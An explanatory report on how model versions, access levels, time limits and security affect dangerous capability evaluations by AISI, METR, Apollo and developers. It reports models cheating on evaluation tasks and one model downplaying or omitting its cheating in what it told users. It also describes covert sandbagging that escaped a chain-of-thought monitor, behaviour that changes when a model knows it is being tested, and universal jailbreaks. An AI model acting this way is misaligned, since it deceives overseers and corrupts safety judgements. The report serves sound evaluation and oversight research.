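# How operations and security affect dangerous capability evaluations

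## What it takes to run a dangerous capability evaluation

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. Most concern cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, or AI systems that act on their own in ways people cannot easily stop. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. These safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from giving harmful help. Governments use the results to anticipate future risks.

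Evaluators measure something safer that resembles the danger, because they cannot let a model attack a working power grid or coach a novice through making a pathogen. They then use the results to argue about what the model could do in the real case. Whether that argument holds depends heavily on practical matters: which model the evaluators received, how long they had it, what computing environment they used, and who set the terms of access.

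### Kinds of test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in October 2024, describes its main methods. Of these, question sets take the fewest resources. The evaluator asks the model a long list of questions, and a second language model grades the answers against rubrics that domain experts wrote. AISI calibrates these automatic graders against human experts' scores. Question sets cover many topics quickly, but they don't closely resemble real use, and AISI advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

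In an agent task, the model works through a problem over many steps. Software called a harness gives the model its tools, connects it to an isolated computing environment called a sandbox, runs it on tasks and records what it does. Many cyber tasks follow the "capture the flag" format, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. Each run produces a transcript, the full record of the model's reasoning, actions and results. A token budget limits how much text, counted in word fragments called tokens, the model may read and write in one attempt.

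Cyber ranges are agent tasks on a larger scale. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks that experts build around a chain of attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI found that in spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's ranges at the time had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing one was weaker evidence that a model could attack a well-defended company.

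An uplift study measures how much a model adds to what people can already do. Participants attempt a task with the model's help, and the evaluator compares them with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies are slow and need careful design. Expert red teaming needs fewer people. Specialists probe the model for days, usually trying each scenario once.

AISI uses quick automated tests to decide when to run slower ones. The automated tests take a few days. A surprising result triggers one or two weeks of manual work, and a worrying result from that work can lead to several weeks of red teaming and human studies. The weakness of this scheme is that if the automated tests miss a dangerous capability (a false negative), nobody runs the later tests that might have caught it. AISI lists this as an open question.

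### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models and publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers biological, cyber and AI research capabilities, and cites outside testing to support its assessment of AI research capabilities. Developers have the deepest access to their models, but they also have a commercial stake in the results.

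A third-party evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests the model. Some are government institutes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, but that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Other evaluators are specialist firms, such as the security company Irregular, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives a success rate of 39% on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

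METR, a nonprofit that studies what models can do autonomously, accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and tokens. Developers took part in twelve of the fifteen model evaluation reports that METR lists. The other three cover the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. An evaluator can test these models without permission, but to test a closed model before release it needs the consent of the developer, who can attach terms.

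### One evaluation from start to finish

In November 2025 METR spent two weeks evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and published a dated log of the work. It wanted to know whether this model, or its successors over the next six months, could automate AI research or keep themselves running beyond human control. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement.

On 4 November METR received an early checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its training. On 5 November it gained access through a second channel that also showed the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before or between its answers and actions. That channel came without "zero data retention", a promise that the developer keeps no copies, so METR could read the model's reasoning only by letting OpenAI keep copies of the test material. METR also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions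 on 5 November. It received a newer checkpoint on 7 November and answers to the most critical questions on 10 November.

On 11 November METR learned that the newer checkpoint was the final one. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have distorted the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. METR collected its main results after that notice and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

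The main result was a "time horizon". METR estimates how long each of its 170 tasks takes a skilled person, fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths, and reads off the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The answer was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Several decisions lay behind that number. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget so far, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, people confirmed 14, and METR scored those 14 as failures. A review of failed runs turned up seven tasks that looked faulty. METR reported what happened to the estimate when it chose differently:

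| Choice | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure, all tasks kept | 2 h 42 min |
| Cheating counts as failure, seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counts as success, all tasks kept | about 3 h 50 min |
| Cheating counts as success, seven faulty tasks removed | about 5 h 15 min |
| OpenAI's own Codex harness, on a slightly different task set | under 1 h |

None of these choices would have changed the conclusion, because METR had left a wide margin. Its worst-case projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and it judged that even 20 hours would be too short to pose either danger.

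METR relied on OpenAI's word for questions that no test could settle in two weeks. OpenAI stated that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that no training had pushed the model to hide its reasoning, and that it had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff then reviewed and approved the report, which METR published on 19 November.

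### Two senses of operational security

Operational security in this field means keeping secrets from intruders and containing the model being tested. The secrets include unreleased products and methods for getting harmful help out of a model. AISI restricts each project to a named list of staff, gives each main AI company and each pre-release test its own code name, and regularly attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Developers also worry about the evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

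Containment means limiting the model to the targets and actions that the test permits. After its agents acted against real people during a 2026 cyber test, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then resumed most testing with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Both kinds of protection can weaken the test. When only a few staff are cleared, fewer colleagues can spot a mistake. A model without internet access may look less capable than it is, and AISI had given its agents access because real attackers have it.

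### From a failed test to a safety claim

Suppose a model fails every task in an evaluation. To conclude that the released model cannot do the dangerous thing, one has to accept five premises:

1. The model tested matches the one released, and safeguards did not hide its abilities.
2. The model had the time and compute to show its best.
3. The environment was what the evaluator believed it to be.
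4. The people who built, ran and graded the test did so as specified.
5. The published account is complete and timely.

Evaluators need to be careful about which version of a model they test. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company offers one underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong cyber and biology safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, for organisations it has approved. A refusal from Fable reveals little about what Mythos can do. AISI therefore asks developers for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. The version tested may also be older than the one released. When Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, the accompanying observations from METR (2026) dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot.

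Time and compute matter because performance depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a class of software flaws. With a better harness, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Good elicitation takes time to develop, and METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, which it tested on five tasks. A model might also hold back on purpose. METR looked for signs of this in 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found none, but it thought the model could easily have recognised the tasks as tests.

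An environment can give the model less or more access than the evaluator realizes. Some of METR's seven faulty tasks required tools that its agent did not have, so failing them did not show inability. A sandbox with an unnoticed route to the internet lets the model reach help, or real targets, that the evaluator thinks are out of reach.

AISI reviews and approves the test design and a draft of the report before the model arrives, to try to keep deadline pressure from shaping the work. Evaluators still have to make some judgements afterwards, because the final prompts and settings depend on experiments they can start only once they have access to the model.

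The public may see only part of the evidence from a sound test. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred.

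The five premises support the conclusion only if they all hold. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be 59%. If any premise is false, the model's failure on the test is much weaker evidence of safety, though this doesn't mean the model is dangerous.

### Why success proves more than failure

Interpreting a success takes far fewer assumptions than interpreting a failure. If a model really completes a task, it is capable of that task, however short the test or clumsy the harness. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound on the model's capability. They argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the limit. METR (2026) chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound for Claude Mythos 5, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide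 one. METR relied instead on the general trend in AI progress and a little extra information from Anthropic.

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse, where the evaluator has to find only what attackers could find. An evaluator who has a helpful-only model and can train it further might find more than attackers would. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations achieve this, and the advantage disappears if someone steals the weights. A model acting on its own, by contrast, might use abilities that no human has ever drawn out. In 2025, METR responded to this problem by projecting the capability trend forward and leaving a margin. That seems reasonable under uncertainty, but it is a forecast, and METR conceded that an algorithmic breakthrough could break the trend.

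Errors can also produce a false positive, a result that overstates a model's dangerous capability. Cheating is one cause. GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of about 11 hours when METR (2026) counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score can also be too high if evaluators tune the harness on the test tasks, so AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing. Even a genuine success on an undefended range sets a lower bound on the model's capability only against undefended networks, not defended ones.

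### Validity and trustworthiness

A score is valid if it measures the capability, and a report is trustworthy if an outsider can rely on it. Charnock and colleagues make a similar distinction when they list rigour and stakeholder confidence as separate benefits of wider access. Trustworthiness can improve without validity. For example, METR wrote that none of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol was a robust measurement, which makes its report easier to trust but doesn't make the score more valid.

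When much of the evidence comes from the developer, readers have to trust the developer as well as the evaluator. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. This information may well be accurate, and it covers far more than METR could test in ten business days. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR had to guess how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones. Confidential information from OpenAI later made METR more confident in its projection, but readers cannot check that information.

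## Which version of the model the evaluator can test

A developer can offer an evaluator an unfinished snapshot of a model, the finished model with its filters running, or a helpful-only version. The developer also decides whether the evaluator sees only the model's answers or some of the computation behind them. Each choice can change the result of a test.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

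Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts to the model and reads its responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the evaluator chooses. With white-box access, the evaluator can view and change the model's internal state while it runs.

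Black-box access, as Charnock and colleagues use the term, can include checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the raw chain of thought, and a switch for turning off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers for harmful content. An evaluator who can only chat with a filtered model before release therefore has black-box access, and so does one who has an unfiltered version and can read all of its reasoning.

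An evaluator with black-box access sees only a sample of what the model might do. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the developer can let the evaluator see the logarithms of the probabilities that the model computes for each possible next token. The evaluator can add these up across the tokens of an answer to calculate how likely the model is to give it, even if it never appears in testing. This works only for wording the evaluator has thought to check. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, which gives a better idea of the most the model can do.

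White-box access lets an evaluator see a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and its gradients, which show how small changes would alter its output. The evaluator can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect signs in the activations that the model is deceiving someone or deliberately underperforming. The evaluator can also suppress an internal pattern and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

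Charnock and colleagues combine model access with information from the developer into three access levels. Each level also sets a minimum length of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought and a switch for the classifiers | System prompt, topics covered in and excluded from training data, assertions about internal tests, a list of safeguards and their performance | Minor updates and low-risk models |
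| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control over how the model samples its answers, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Adds the settings used when the model runs and detailed evaluation methods | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full access to activations, gradients and classifiers, and fine-tuning towards a custom objective | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

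They believe these levels match the standards of access in the EU's Code of Practice, and that developers could offer AL2 today. They support this with separate precedents. For example, OpenAI has allowed fine-tuning on custom data and shown log-probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given government institutes details of their classifiers. They don't name an evaluation that had all of these at once. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

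Most of the evidence that evaluators find more with deeper access comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues cite Casper and colleagues (2024) for the finding that black-box methods are unreliable at detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and jailbreaks (ways of getting past its safeguards). They also cite Che and colleagues (2025) for the finding that attacks on a model's internals can uncover dangerous capabilities that prompting misses. These findings are good evidence that black-box tests produce false negatives, but they don't show how often deeper access would change a conclusion about a leading closed model.

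Most known mismatches between tested and released models arise from which version evaluators reach through the black-box interface, a simpler cause than a lack of white-box access.

### Early checkpoints

The best-known early case is the Alignment Research Center's 2023 test of GPT-4 before its release. The center's evaluation team, which later became METR, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. The team had only early versions and could not fine-tune them. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that the team did not have the final version, which had improvements, such as a longer context, relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the early versions. The team's negative result therefore applied to a weaker model than the one the public received.

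Evaluators still receive unfinished models. Before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic shared an earlier snapshot with AISI, but used the final snapshot for its own evaluations unless it stated otherwise. AISI's snapshot completed The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network, in 8 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, a similar range with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, as far as any model AISI had tested.

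AISI's success on The Last Ones probably carries over to the released model, since later training usually adds capability. Its near miss on Doing Life gives little reason to think that the released model could not finish, because a little more training might have been enough for the last step.

Developers can give evaluators more time by sharing an early snapshot, but an earlier snapshot may differ more from the final model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly in the last weeks before release. One remedy is to test several snapshots and look at the trend, as Anthropic does internally before making its final judgement on the release candidate. An outside evaluator can do the same only if the developer supplies more than one snapshot.

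Developers can also give evaluators a version very close to the final one. In spring 2026, OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a "representative launch checkpoint" of GPT-5.5. This is better than an early snapshot, though the evaluator still relies on the developer to judge what counts as representative.

Changing versions also make it harder to compare models over time. OpenAI reported in GPT-5.5's system card that the model completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and doesn't explain the difference. If AISI reran the test, the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from the figures it first published.

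### When safeguards hide capability

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on online influence campaigns, the fully trained model refused the tasks. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version, which remained well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself. Only the helpful-only result supports a conclusion about capability, because a model may refuse tasks it is able to do.

Without a helpful-only version, evaluators have to decide how to score refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a benchmark of 156 questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct to get a cautious upper bound. The gap implies that Astra refused about 15% of the questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, excludes refused questions from its calculations, which would give Astra a score of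 about 57% on this benchmark.

The choice didn't change the outcome here, because all three figures exceed OpenAI's warning threshold of 36.4%, but it could for a model closer to the threshold. It also affects how readers should interpret progress. Some of Astra's biology scores rose sharply over those of earlier models, and OpenAI attributes most of the increase to more frequent refusals, which its method counts as successes.

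A helpful-only version avoids this guesswork, but it is trained differently and may also differ in ability. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary Astra model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35 (higher is better). The helpful-only version did slightly better on two other biology tests. For the protein test, OpenAI reports the higher of the two scores, which seems sensible when the aim is to find the most a model can do.

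When CAISI's experts probed GPT-5.5's cyber abilities, they used the launch version and switched to a version with reduced refusals whenever the launch version refused. The second version had reduced refusals specifically for cyber tasks, so an evaluator studying biology would have needed a different one.

### Modes that use more compute

Developers also sell the same model in several configurations. OpenAI's "Pro" models use parallel test-time compute, which means they make several attempts at an answer at once and combine them. The system card released with GPT-5.4 Pro covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version without this feature. Critics objected that Pro had no system card of its own.

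OpenAI says the two versions share one underlying model. It gave the same reason for not rerunning its GPT-5 safety evaluations in the parallel setting. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI again described the standard model's results as "strong proxies" for Pro's. But it tested Pro separately in certain cases because it judged that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

Making that exception means accepting the critics' main point. More attempts can raise a capability score a lot even when the weights stay the same. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time on a single attempt, and solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. A parallel mode won't always gain this much, because it has to recognise which of its attempts is right. But that is easy in many cyber tasks, where the model can check whether it found the hidden text.

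If the standard model fails badly, the Pro version probably fails too, but if the standard model falls just short of a threshold, the evaluator needs to test Pro. An outside evaluator could approximate Pro by running the standard model many times and having a model choose the best answer, but could not reproduce it exactly, because OpenAI's public interface doesn't show the full reasoning behind each attempt.

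### What METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR a better set of versions than the 2023 team received. METR had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw chain of thought, along with a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR doesn't say which findings came from which item, but an evaluator can use each one to settle a different question.

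With the final checkpoint, METR could test the same weights OpenAI planned to release, so later training could not make its results outdated. If the ordinary model failed a task and the helpful-only model, which OpenAI calls "railfree", succeeded, METR would know that safeguards had caused the failure. The harness guide helped METR avoid another possible cause of failure, a poor set of tools.

The raw chain of thought shows how a model reached its result. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason extensively about the evaluation environment. AISI gave the same model machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets. In its reasoning, the model often described its strategy as cheating, but it then played this down or left it out of its message to the user. An evaluator who saw only the final message could have mistaken some of those results for genuine ones.

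AISI had the full chain of thought for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore advises caution when using reasoning to compare the three models. A newer model may appear to scheme more only because the evaluator can see more of its reasoning.

The questionnaire covered matters that METR could not test. OpenAI also shared benchmark scores and reports of incidents from its internal use of the model. METR relied on the scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research.

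All the model access that METR lists counts as black-box in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. METR points out that if future models misbehave less in tests, such access cannot show whether they have become safer or have learned in training to avoid detection. METR thinks that answering this important question would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### The missing check on GPT-5.5's safeguards

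To test safeguards, unlike capabilities, the evaluator needs the filters switched on, in exactly the configuration that the public will use. The testing of GPT-5.5 did not meet this requirement.

According to OpenAI's system card for the model, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different forbidden requests. Experts developed it in six hours, and it got the model to produce prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI provided, including in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked because of what OpenAI calls "a configuration issue in the version provided". OpenAI doesn't say what the issue was or why it didn't supply a corrected version in time.

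OpenAI had some other evidence that its changes worked. It ran separate campaigns with outside red-teamers, and reports that the final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak OpenAI had verified from them. That shows that OpenAI fixed known problems, but it is weaker evidence that the configuration would block new attacks, which AISI would have looked for.

AISI's tests of the next model, GPT-5.6, suggest that the missing check mattered. AISI tested the model's safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made changes after each. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. These results don't show that GPT-5.5's final safeguards failed, but an update made in response to a jailbreak clearly needs a new test before anyone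 relies on it.

### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

A model that recognises it is being tested can behave differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this "evaluation awareness" makes black-box tests increasingly unreliable. Apollo specialises in testing models for deception, and wrote the piece with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing.

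Evaluators usually detect evaluation awareness by reading the chain of thought, where a model may write that it seems to be in a test. Apollo is concerned that a model can recognise a test without writing this down. Its main evidence comes from Anthropic, which examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found unwritten signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written ones. Using a later method that translates activations into text, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time when the model had never mentioned it.

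Apollo also has evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often it took covert actions, such as hiding important information from a user. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the experiment shows cause and effect. It required editing the model's reasoning partway through, which standard black-box access doesn't allow.

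Apollo makes three requests:

- Evaluators should receive, at a minimum, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations.
- If a developer has a way to suppress evaluation awareness inside the model, outside evaluators should be able to use it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour.
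- Outside evaluators should have access equivalent to that of internal ones, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

Much of this list requires less access than the term "white-box" implies. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning and viewing activations as grey-box. They reserve "white-box" for changing the activations, which Apollo's second request requires.

Apollo would benefit from the access it asks for, but its key measurements come from Anthropic and from the project with OpenAI, so they don't depend on Apollo's word alone. A more serious limitation is that these measurements cover how often a model misbehaves, while dangerous capability evaluations mostly test what a model can do. The worry in those evaluations is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. There is little evidence that current models do this unprompted. When Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive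 to answer questions wrongly, the model's accuracy didn't fall.

Even so, results published since May strengthen Apollo's argument. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, the test shows only that it can sandbag covertly, not that it tends to. But evaluators can no longer be confident that reading the chain of thought will rule out sandbagging.

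A fall in written evaluation awareness is hard to interpret for the same reason. Apollo found such awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model might recognise tests less often, or it might mention them less. Probes on the model's activations could help distinguish these explanations, but nobody has yet shown that they can do so reliably enough for a safety decision.

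### Theft, misuse and staff time

Developers' most serious reason for refusing deeper access is the risk of theft. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used log-probabilities to uncover details of a model's size and architecture, and other work suggesting that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of a model or even its weights. They reply that evaluators can work at the developer's offices or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Temporary accounts and logs of every action would add protection.

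This addresses the risk that an evaluator copies the weights directly. It works less well against reconstruction, because the interface's outputs leak the information. Limiting the number of queries would help, but would also limit the test. Other tools, such as secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer that neither side can inspect freely), could in principle let an evaluator compute results without seeing the secrets. Charnock and colleagues think these tools need to become more efficient and easier to run before developers can depend on them. Apollo says only that sensitive evaluations could take place in isolated environments, and leaves the details to researchers.

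Misuse is a weaker objection to white-box access in particular, because developers already give trusted evaluators helpful-only models under black-box arrangements. A dishonest evaluator could already use one to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked record of successful jailbreaks could help criminals. Deeper access adds some danger, since an evaluator who can fine-tune a model might make it more harmful. Charnock and colleagues propose staff screening, legal agreements and a separation of duties, so that no single person has access to everything. How well these measures work depends on the evaluator's own security.

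The staffing objection is that someone at the company has to build the interface, supervise its use and answer questions, probably while colleagues are preparing a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and shared standards, which would shorten negotiations. This would reduce the burden but not remove it, because a liaison also takes staff time. But OpenAI did build a special interface for outside testers of GPT-5.6's safeguards. It showed them the reasoning of the monitor that screens for harmful content and how the classifiers labelled each message. AISI also received the exact wording of the policies. This was grey-box access to the safeguards and not to the model, but it shows that a developer can find the staff when it expects to benefit from the results.

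The objections are a better reason for caution about full white-box access than for withholding everything beyond black-box access. Letting evaluators fine-tune the model and see some of its activations on the developer's own servers would address much of Apollo's concern with less risk. A developer could start with one evaluator and one model, which would also provide the missing evidence about what evaluators can find in closed models with deeper access.

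### Access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's terms for testing Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, varied by evaluator. SecureBio had the widest choice of versions: a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only version for biology, and two configurations with safeguards, so it could study capabilities and safeguards separately. OpenAI switched off its classifiers for the capability tests. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

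SecureBio used the ordinary checkpoint for its main biological knowledge scores, leaving out questions the model refused to answer, but used the helpful-only version for longer tasks, such as reproducing published biological AI models. A reader can't tell from the access terms alone which version produced a particular number.

Four private red-teaming firms tested the safeguards through a grey-box interface that showed them which stage had blocked a request. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI had shared the monitor's reasoning with testers for GPT-5.6 but doesn't mention doing so here, so the two sets of results may not be directly comparable.

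AISI studied whether people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. In the limited time it had, it completed four tests on single questions but could not complete those in which the model acts over many steps. The ordinary user interface also did not consistently provide reasoning summaries, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. AISI had intended to use such summaries to monitor its own cyber evaluations.

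AISI's completed tests suggest that access to the chain of thought is becoming less valuable. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain 93% of the time, up from 48%. AISI cautioned that the mathematics result might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training, and AISI didn't test whether Astra could evade a monitor. But a model that can do more without writing its reasoning, and can better control what it does write, gives a black-box evaluator less evidence.

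## How long evaluators have

Outside evaluators have typically had three to fifteen working days to evaluate a leading model, and they spend much of that time on work other than testing.

### Documented access windows

Developers and evaluators sometimes publish how long an evaluation lasted. Chen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected these figures with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and advises readers to check the original documents. Some of the best-documented cases since August 2025 are:

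| Model | Published | Evaluator | Access or testing time | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI, Apollo | Less than a week | Up to 5 | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | Eight days from 13 November | 6 | Chen, quoting Anthropic |
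| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | Three working days | 3 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week each for biology and cyber | 5 each | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April (eight days) | 6 | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | Ten business days | 10 | METR |

These cases may not be typical, because many reports leave out how long evaluators had access. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is one example.

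Access times can also be misleading when the units are unclear. Chen found that OpenAI reported 15 days for METR's work on o3 in 2025, while METR reported three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days. By Chen's figures, METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Its access grew to three weeks for o3 and GPT-5, then fell to about two weeks.

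### Why calendar days overstate working time

After learning of the possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had at most three working days to rerun its tests before sharing a draft report with OpenAI.

Even without such a setback, an evaluator has to connect its harness, fix errors, read transcripts and respond to the developer's review. As an illustration, with invented figures, ten working days might go like this:

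| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Set up accounts and connect the harness |
| 2 | Try a few tasks and fix errors in how the model uses its tools |
| 3–4 | Run all the tasks on an early checkpoint |
| 5 | Receive the final checkpoint and repeat the trial run |
| 6–7 | Run all the tasks on the final checkpoint |
| 8 | Read transcripts and rerun tasks that broke |
| 9 | Analyse the results and write the report |
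| 10 | Answer the developer's comments on the draft |

Only the work on days 6 and 7, and part of day 8, produces results for the final model. The earlier runs still help, because they expose faults in the harness. If the evaluator had 20 days and the other work took no longer, it could spend 12 days running tasks on the final model instead of two. In practice, more runs would mean more transcripts to read, but doubling the window could still much more than double the testing time. With three days, the evaluator could do little except run tests it had already prepared.

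The hours people work matter as well as the number of days. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for ways past its safeguards over ten days. They worked about 380 hours, or 20 hours each. Three of their 46 reports, about one for every 127 hours of work, contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a bioweapon. OpenAI said its monitor would have blocked all three.

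FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, spent 80 hours over one week testing the same model's safeguards. It found no complete bypass that still produced high-quality answers. If serious findings came at random and at the same rate as in OpenAI's campaign, a team working 80 hours would have a 53% chance of finding none. The two teams had different skills and methods, so this is a rough estimate, but a short test could easily miss a weakness that a longer one would find.

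Time limits also affect studies with human participants. Anthropic ran trials in which biology experts wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus with a model's help:

| Model | Time allowed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 |

The scores rise with the time allowed. The group using Opus 4.6 may have done worse because the model helped them less than Opus 4.5 helped its group, or because they had one day less. Anthropic acknowledged that the difference in time could explain some of the results.

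### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to Chen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

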